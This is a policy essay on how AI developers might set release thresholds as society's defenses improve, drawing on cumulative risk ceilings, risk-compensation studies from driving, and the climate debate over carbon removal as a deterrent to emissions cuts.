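The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each release adds only a little risk but the total eventually becomes unacceptable. It says that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they base decisions on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists.

In the running example, attackers have a 1% chance of success without AI. Suppose five developers each release a model that raises that chance by another 2 percentage points. With an 80% defense, each release adds 40 units of harm a year and would be within a limit of 40 units per release.

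| Releases so far | Attackers' chance of success before defenses | Harm added by AI, 80% defense | Harm added by AI, 90% defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 5% | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 7% | 120 | 60 |
| 4 | 9% | 160 | 80 |
| 5 | 11% | 200 | 100 |

A fixed ceiling of 100 units for all AI models together would give a different result. With the 80% defense, the ceiling would allow two releases and block the third. With the 90% defense, it would allow all five. The capability threshold can therefore rise as defenses improve while the level of tolerable risk stays fixed.

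A fixed ceiling also accounts correctly for a rival's release. If one company has already published a model that adds 80 units, whatever its reasons, only 20 remain for everyone else. If only marginal risk were limited, the next company could add 40 more, and so could the one after that.

Other industries sometimes limit total risk. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three. The total hardly changed, but the regulator no longer had to approve each danger separately. For AI, the limit would have to cover several companies as well as several dangers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers' policies often lack a method for adding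 up different risks within a single company.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should set the ceiling through a democratic process, because it represents the total risk that society is willing to accept. Without such a process, developers set the ceiling implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders can't easily tell what it is. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen.

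Agreeing on a number would be difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Risk estimates for AI are also too unreliable to enforce a ceiling precisely, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A ceiling could still show when a series of small steps had gone too far, even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of two or three.

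A society could also choose to raise the ceiling because AI brought large benefits. That would be a public decision about how much harm to accept, unlike a rise that happens because each developer compares its model with the previous one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning about accumulation for open-weight models. It also calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested" and finds little concrete evidence that most of them work against AI-related harm. Regulators could therefore set a ceiling now, but they have little evidence for raising capability thresholds beneath it.

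### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. If developers or users respond to better defenses this way, some of the expected safety gain will disappear even if nobody decides to raise a threshold. The best evidence on risk compensation comes from driving, and it is mixed.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman concluded that the benefit was close to zero, because drivers responded by taking more risks and because people would have bought some of the protection anyway. His data over time suggested that fewer people died inside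 cars, but that pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents increased. His comparison between states did not show the same shift.

Aschenbrenner, Biehl and colleagues compared taxis in a Munich fleet that were the same except that some had antilock brakes, which help a driver keep control during hard braking. Over three years, the two groups had similar accident rates. Instruments in some of the taxis recorded more extreme braking in the ones with antilock brakes, and observers posing as passengers saw their drivers take curves more sharply. The drivers seem to have used the better brakes to drive more aggressively.

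In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence of compensation, in which people who wear belts drive more carelessly and so endanger others. They used data on seat belt use across the United States and took into account that people may be more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous. Belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated.

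The difference may depend on what the protection does. A driver can feel antilock brakes working and use them to go faster, while a seat belt doesn't change how a car handles. Taxi drivers also have a financial reason to hurry, as do AI developers, who earn money by releasing capable models quickly. But studies of driving cannot show how much developers would compensate for better defenses.

In the running example, a defense that improves from 80% to 90% should cut the marginal risk from 40 units to 20. If developers became slightly less careful and released models with 3 points of uplift instead of 2, the risk would be 30, and this compensation would cancel half the gain. To detect it, an analyst would have to compare models released before and after the defense improved.

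Raising the threshold to 4 points is different because the developer chooses to offset the whole safety gain, so the marginal risk stays at 40 however much society spends on the defense. Whether this is a good rule depends on how much people benefit from the more capable model and whether those who bear the risk share in the benefit. The pedestrians in Peltzman's study bore the risk of faster driving but did not benefit from it. Evidence about drivers can't settle the question, because the developer's response is already known.

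A public rule for raising release thresholds as defenses improve has some advantages over a gradual loss of caution. Outsiders can object to the rule and check whether the developer lowers the threshold when defenses get worse. The rule could also require developers to keep part of each safety gain instead of using all of it to justify riskier releases.

Many industries already require companies to reduce risk below the maximum allowed. Koessler and colleagues describe a system with two limits. A company may not exceed the upper limit, and between the two it must reduce risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Suppose an AI developer had an upper limit of 40 units and a lower limit of 10,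 and a better defense cut its risk from 40 to 20. It could release a more capable model that raised the risk again only if keeping the extra safety would cost far more than it was worth. Critics say this approach is vague and can stifle innovation, but it does not let a developer use up a safety gain automatically.

### Partial, delayed and reversible credit

A developer could count only part of an improvement in defenses, wait before counting it, or count it only for models it can withdraw. The table compares several rules for a defense that improves from 80% to 90% and later falls back.

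| Rule | Uplift allowed | Marginal risk at 90% | Marginal risk after a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for the improvement | 2 points | 20 | 40 |
| Half credit, counting the defense as 85% | 2.7 points | 27 | 53 |
| Full credit, open weights | 4 points | 40 | 80 |
| Full credit, hosted model withdrawn after the fall | 4 points | 40 | 0 |

Half credit reduces the damage if the defense weakens, but the risk still exceeds the limit of 40. A developer could instead base the credit on the chance that the defense will weaken. If there is a one-in-five chance that it will drop to 80%, an uplift of 3.3 points keeps the expected risk at 40, the average of a four-in-five chance of 33 units and a one-in-five chance of 67. If the limit is meant to hold even in bad cases, the developer of an open-weight model should count only the lowest level to which the defense might plausibly fall while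 the model is still useful to attackers.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* supports this caution. It recommends setting thresholds well below the intolerable level, with a margin of safety that is especially important for open weights because almost all current safeguards are unreliable. Public funding for defenses can also end abruptly, as recent US federal decisions have shown.

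Delayed credit means waiting to count an improvement in defenses until it has lasted for some time and testers have confirmed it against the new model. During a one-year wait in the example, the marginal risk would be 20 units instead of 40, but people would go a year without whatever benefits the more capable model offers. Waiting can reveal that attackers have found a way around a new defense, but it can't show that the defense will last, so a developer that waits before publishing weights still needs a margin of safety.

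The period covered by the estimate matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit a company's yearly planning, though they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. Someone who downloads a model in 2026 could use it in an attack in 2029, but a one-year estimate would count only the defenses of 2026.

Reversible credit for defenses allows the most capability for the least lasting risk, but only if the developer notices when defenses lapse and restricts access. Withdrawing a hosted model will do little good if a rival has since published an equally capable open one. A developer could make its promise to restrict access more credible by announcing in advance which measurement would trigger the restriction, and by letting someone else do the measuring.

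The timing of a change also matters. One reason Koessler and colleagues give for thresholds is that a company sets them before it knows the test results, so it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. A company that reassesses society's resilience when a profitable model is ready for release has a strong incentive to find that it has improved. Reviewing thresholds on a fixed schedule, before testing the next model, would reduce this problem.

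Developers know more about their models, but government agencies are better placed to do the review because they know more about attackers and about weaknesses in public systems. The review would need the power to lower thresholds as well as raise them. Tse and colleagues' definition allows for this because it uses society's resilience at the time of release. Lowering a threshold can't undo the release of weights that are already public, but regulators could count the extra risk against the ceiling for later releases. In the example of the five models, if the defense's effectiveness fell from 90% to 80%, the total would rise from 100 units to 200, and no developer could add another model until the defense recovered or the ceiling changed.

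## What carbon removal shows about relying on promised defenses

When a developer counts a defense that nobody has built, it accepts a risk now in return for protection later. Climate policy has a longer record of this kind of trade. Many plans for limiting global warming assume that people will remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later this century, and some researchers argue that this assumption has excused slower cuts in emissions.

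Climate researchers call such cuts mitigation. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by Negative Emissions Technologies*, define mitigation deterrence as the prospect that people will cut less, or later, because they introduce or merely consider another response to climate change. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it does harm when the other response is a worse substitute than people believed, for example because it arrives late or lacks side benefits such as cleaner air.

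### How future removals entered climate plans

Researchers use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate, to find the cheapest way to meet a climate target. The models discount future costs, so a dollar spent later counts for less than a dollar spent now. At an illustrative discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $100 in 50 years counts as less than $9 today. In the cheapest plan, that removal therefore takes priority over a cut that costs $50 a tonne now, even if nobody has built the equipment.

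The main form of removal in these models was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which an operator grows plants that absorb carbon dioxide, burns them for energy and stores the resulting carbon dioxide underground. McLaren (2020) writes in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* that the technology was almost purely a concept in the late 2000s. But the models already included both bioenergy and carbon capture, so combining them was easy. Modelers first adopted removal because it made plans cheaper. As emissions kept rising, removing carbon later became almost the only way for the models to meet a strict target.

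By 2020, nearly 90% of scenarios that limited warming to 2°C, and all those that limited it to 1.5°C, included enough carbon removal to make net global emissions negative around mid-century, according to Legal Planet's *Negative Emissions* (2020).

A study of the European Union's climate target shows how carbon removal can replace emissions cuts. The EU aimed to reduce its emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. When modelers added bioenergy with carbon capture, the cheapest plan still met the target, but industry cut its emissions by 65% instead of 78%, and buildings cut theirs by 36% instead of 87%. Almost 90% of the carbon dioxide removed replaced cuts included in the plan without this technology. If the removal then failed, the EU would have decades of building renovation to catch up on.

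### Earlier technological promises

Other technologies made slower emissions cuts look acceptable before carbon removal did. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides the history of climate targets into five phases.

| Form of target | Landmark summit | Main technological promises | Results by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
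| Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Rio, 1992 | Nuclear power, forests, energy efficiency | The UK completed one more nuclear plant, and land use released carbon overall |
| Percentage cuts in emissions | Kyoto, 1997 | Cleaner fuels, efficiency, carbon capture at power stations | Efficiency fell far short of its potential, and capture got little further than research facilities |
| A limit on carbon dioxide in the air | Copenhagen, 2009 | Carbon capture, including with bioenergy | Negligible use |
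| A total carbon budget | Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Removal to balance the budget | Unproven at scale |
| A temperature limit | Paris, 2015 | Removal to reverse an overshoot | Unproven at scale |

Carbon capture at fossil-fuel power stations is a clear example of this pattern. In the models, retrofitting coal plants with capture cost less than closing them. Companies could call new plants "capture-ready", which helped them keep building, but very few plants ever captured their emissions.

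McLaren and Markusson argue that scientists can make a promise sincerely and that politicians then find gradual policies easier to defend, because better options seem to be on the way. They think the next promise may be solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space.

This history gives better evidence for the order of events than for their cause. Its national examples come mainly from the UK, and it cannot show how quickly governments would have cut emissions without the promises. High costs and public opposition would have slowed the cuts anyway.

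### Three routes from a promise to higher emissions

McLaren (2020), in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, estimated how much extra carbon could reach the atmosphere by 2100 because of carbon removal and promises of it. He describes three ways this could happen and gives a plausible worst case for each, not a forecast.

In what McLaren calls "substitution and failure," planners count on a removal, cut emissions less because of it, and never get the removal. Both parts are necessary, because a country that makes all its cuts loses only an additional reduction if the removal fails. McLaren started from scenarios by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, in which people remove 71 to 281 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100. By comparing models with more and less removal, he estimated that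 70% of it replaced cuts. If none of the removal happened, 50 to 197 billion tonnes of extra carbon would stay in the air. A study that also included machines for capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air raised his upper figure to 229 billion.

Carbon removal can also raise emissions through side effects, even when the equipment works. Companies can sell captured carbon dioxide to oil producers, who pump it underground to force out more oil. For each extra barrel, about 82 kilograms of carbon are stored and 117 to 155 are released. Growing crops for bioenergy can also release carbon from soils and forests. McLaren estimated the added emissions at 25 to 79 billion tonnes of carbon from oil and up to 55 billion from land, or 25 to 134 billion in total.

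In the remaining route, people forgo mitigation without a formal plan to replace it. Suppose volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organizers, the landowner and a buyer of carbon credits might each feel free to emit 100 tonnes, although the trees can offset only 100 tonnes in total.

To estimate this effect, McLaren looked at emissions cuts costing more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, because advocates often say that removal will be cheaper than that. In a mid-range emissions scenario, these cuts total about 543 billion tonnes of carbon. He subtracted the 80 to 176 billion tonnes that people could still emit under a 1.5°C target and the 71 to 281 billion that removal was supposed to handle. He treated the remaining 182 to 297 billion tonnes as at risk.

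| Extra carbon by 2100, billion tonnes | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals counted but never delivered | 50 | 156 | 229 |
| Side effects | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Cuts forgone | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total | 371 | 444 | 545 |

Forgone cuts get smaller across the table because plans with more removal include fewer expensive cuts to abandon. The totals equal roughly 34 to 50 years of emissions at the 2020 rate. They would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming at the IPCC's median estimate of how strongly the climate responds, and as much as 1.4°C at its upper estimate.

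These figures are closer to an upper limit than a best guess. McLaren left out ways removal could speed up cuts, such as by making capture equipment cheaper. The worst cases on the three routes also partly conflict, since equipment that never works produces no carbon dioxide to sell to oil companies. McLaren acknowledges this and says the worst outcome would be removal that starts and later fails. The estimate of forgone cuts is especially uncertain because a high price does not show that a government or company would abandon a cut.

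McLaren does not oppose carbon removal and expects the world to need some of it. Markusson, McLaren and colleagues add in *Life in the hole* that slow progress on cutting emissions makes this need increasingly likely.

### Experiments on public support

Most recent experiments have found that telling people about a technical fix does little or nothing to reduce their support for cutting emissions. This is evidence against the idea that promises of such a fix weaken people's resolve.

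Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested 2,284 Americans. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the experiment. Among those who had read about geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% and 14.8% in the other groups. Their support for a carbon tax was slightly lower, at 3.71 on a five-point scale versus 3.81 and 3.80, a difference that was not statistically significant.

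The experiment could rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the chance of donating. Only about 15% of people donated, so a drop of nearly 5 points, which the experiment could not rule out, would mean losing almost a third of the donors.

Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) also found no average effect on support for emissions cuts among 2,509 US residents, in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*. People who read about the risks and benefits of solar geoengineering became less confident that technology could solve climate change without large emissions cuts. Merk and Wagner tested messages about solar geoengineering and carbon removal on about 340,000 Facebook users and found little effect except with extreme messengers or wording.

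In a survey of 984 American adults, learning about certain kinds of carbon removal indirectly lowered support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less threatening, according to the University of Chicago's *Kim Wolske* page. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite a later carbon removal experiment that controlled for the effect of mentioning climate change and found no such drop. They also cite studies in which information about geoengineering increased support for climate action. Together, these experiments make a large effect on public opinion unlikely, at least from a short, balanced description.

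### Why governments and companies may respond differently

Markusson and colleagues argue that studies of individual choices, such as how people respond to reading about geoengineering, miss the institutions that decide when a power station closes and the interests behind them. A company that owns oil fields can gain from the prospect of carbon removal because it makes those fields look valuable for longer. The company may gain more from the promise than from the equipment, which it would have to pay for.

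Rules can also turn removal into a substitute for cuts, even if nobody cares less about the climate. If a government lets companies in a carbon market buy removals instead of cutting emissions, each removal replaces a cut unless the government also lowers the total that companies may emit. A minister may also delay cuts by adopting the cheapest plan from a model.

There is some evidence of such motives. The World Resources Institute says that some oil and gas companies and countries have indicated that they see removal as a way to delay reducing their dependence on fossil fuels. But Markusson and colleagues offer a theory with plausible mechanisms and do not measure how much governments or companies have delayed. The EU example shows a recommendation based on a cost calculation, not what governments did because of it. The experiments therefore do not rule out that governments and companies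 have caused mitigation deterrence, but we cannot use the theory to determine how much.

### The three routes in AI releases

This research is about carbon, but each of McLaren's routes has a counterpart in AI.

A developer can count on a defense that nobody ever builds. In the running example, an open-weight release adds 200 units of harm a year without any defense and 40 with one that stops 80% of attempts. Suppose a developer will release the model only if the added harm is 40 units or less, and does so because a government has promised the defense. If the defense never arrives, the promise has caused all 200 units of harm a year. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the promise did no harm, just as failed carbon removal does none when a country cuts its emissions regardless.

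There is little sign so far that AI developers have relied on promised defenses, since Meta, OpenAI and the other developers of leading open-weight models did not say in 2024 and 2025 that they counted society's defenses in their release decisions. The greater danger is future policies that let resilience raise the release threshold, as the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai does. Promised defenses can fail to appear on schedule, as the second stage of the 2024 US framework for DNA screening did.

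Defensive work can help attackers, as published Firefox fixes did in Epoch AI's test, much as captured carbon dioxide sold to oil producers can help them extract more oil. Developers may also release riskier models because a defense makes them feel safer, an effect called risk compensation.

Developers and governments can also take fewer precautions because they expect a defense, without formally counting on it. A company might spend less on detecting misuse because faster vaccines seem close, or a legislature might postpone rules on safeguards for the same reason, and neither decision would appear in a risk estimate.

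Like the people with the trees, several developers can count on the same limited defense. Suppose a police unit can stop 8 serious AI-assisted crimes a year, and each of three developers expects its model to lead to 10. Each developer assumes the police will stop 80% of the crimes it expects, but the unit faces 30 crimes in total and can stop only 27% of them.

Restrictions can deter defenses too, which is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to relying on a ban.

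To tell whether a developer is using a promised defense to excuse a release, outsiders could ask who is responsible for the defense, who is paying for it and when it is due. They could also watch what the developer does if the defense is late. In McLaren and Markusson's history, new promises kept appearing while the old ones remained undelivered.

### Where the comparison fails

Some defenses that AI developers might credit already work. Mail filters stop fraudulent messages and software companies release patches every week, whereas large-scale carbon removal was still mostly a plan when McLaren made his estimates. A developer that tests a defense against the new model before crediting it is not relying on a promise.

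Releasing a model can help build the defense, whereas burning coal doesn't help build equipment for removing carbon dioxide. Mozilla, for example, made repairs with Mythos Preview, though this required only a restricted release.

Caution also has different consequences for emissions and for AI models. Cutting emissions is expensive but often brings cleaner air, and a country that burns less coal reduces the world's emissions directly. Holding back a model delays its benefits, and it may prevent little harm if a rival soon publishes something equivalent. A developer that stays cautious forever because no defense is perfect would also be making a mistake.

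The AI case is worse in one respect. Carbon removal that arrives late can still lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, though it cannot undo all the damage from the warmer years, whereas a vaccine that arrives after an epidemic cannot save the people who have already died. But the deadlines for promised AI defenses are much sooner, often within a year or two, so people can find out whether the promises were kept while the same company and officials are still in charge.

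### Separate targets

Many governments have set a target of net zero, meaning that removals balance any remaining emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year. It can promise to cut 90 and remove 10, or to cut 50 and remove 50. Both plans reach net zero if the removal works. If it fails, the country still emits 10 million tonnes a year under the first plan and 50 million under the second.

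McLaren, Tyfield and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond “Net-Zero”*, propose that governments set and manage separate targets for carbon removal and emissions cuts. The country would then have to cut 90 million tonnes however well the removal went. McLaren and colleagues argue that combining the targets has exaggerated how much removal to expect and hidden how much investment it needs. Carbon Brief's *The problem with net zero emissions targets* explains that each target would have its own timetable, and that the change would affect carbon trading and how modelers evaluate plans. The World Resources Institute also recommends separate targets.

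Carbon removal still has a role when its targets are kept separate. Carbon Market Watch's *Why separate carbon removals from other climate targets?* (2025) lists three roles that the IPCC gives it: adding to emissions cuts before net zero, balancing the emissions that remain at net zero, and lowering temperatures afterwards.

For AI, a regulator could judge a developer's own safeguards separately from society's defenses. A hosted model might add 200 units of harm a year with neither protection. Under a single limit of 40 units, the developer could have no safeguards and rely on an outside defense that stops 80% of attempts at misuse. Under separate targets, the developer's safeguards might have to stop 75% of misuse by themselves, while the government aimed for the 80% defense on its own schedule. The table assumes that the two kinds of protection fail for unrelated reasons.

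| Invented case | Single limit, no safeguards | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works as planned | 40 | 10 |
| The outside defense fails | 200 | 50 |
| The developer's safeguards fail | 40 | 40 |

Separate targets are much safer if the outside defense fails. But when everything works, the risk is 10 units although society would have accepted 40, and legitimate users may face more refused requests as a result. The rule would be even stricter for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. Developers could publish a dangerous open-weight model only if the regulator gave some credit to society's defenses.

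A less rigid version would let developers count existing defenses that someone has tested against the new model, and keep all expected defenses in the separate target. This would address the problem McLaren describes, because a promise could no longer make a release look safer. Governments would still have a reason to build the expected defenses, and developers could count them once they worked.

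Anthropic came close to separating its own safeguards from society's defenses when it released Claude Fable 5 based on those safeguards. But without a published target for patching, outsiders had nothing to measure the maintainers' backlog against when they judged whether the safeguards were strong enough to make up for the backlog.
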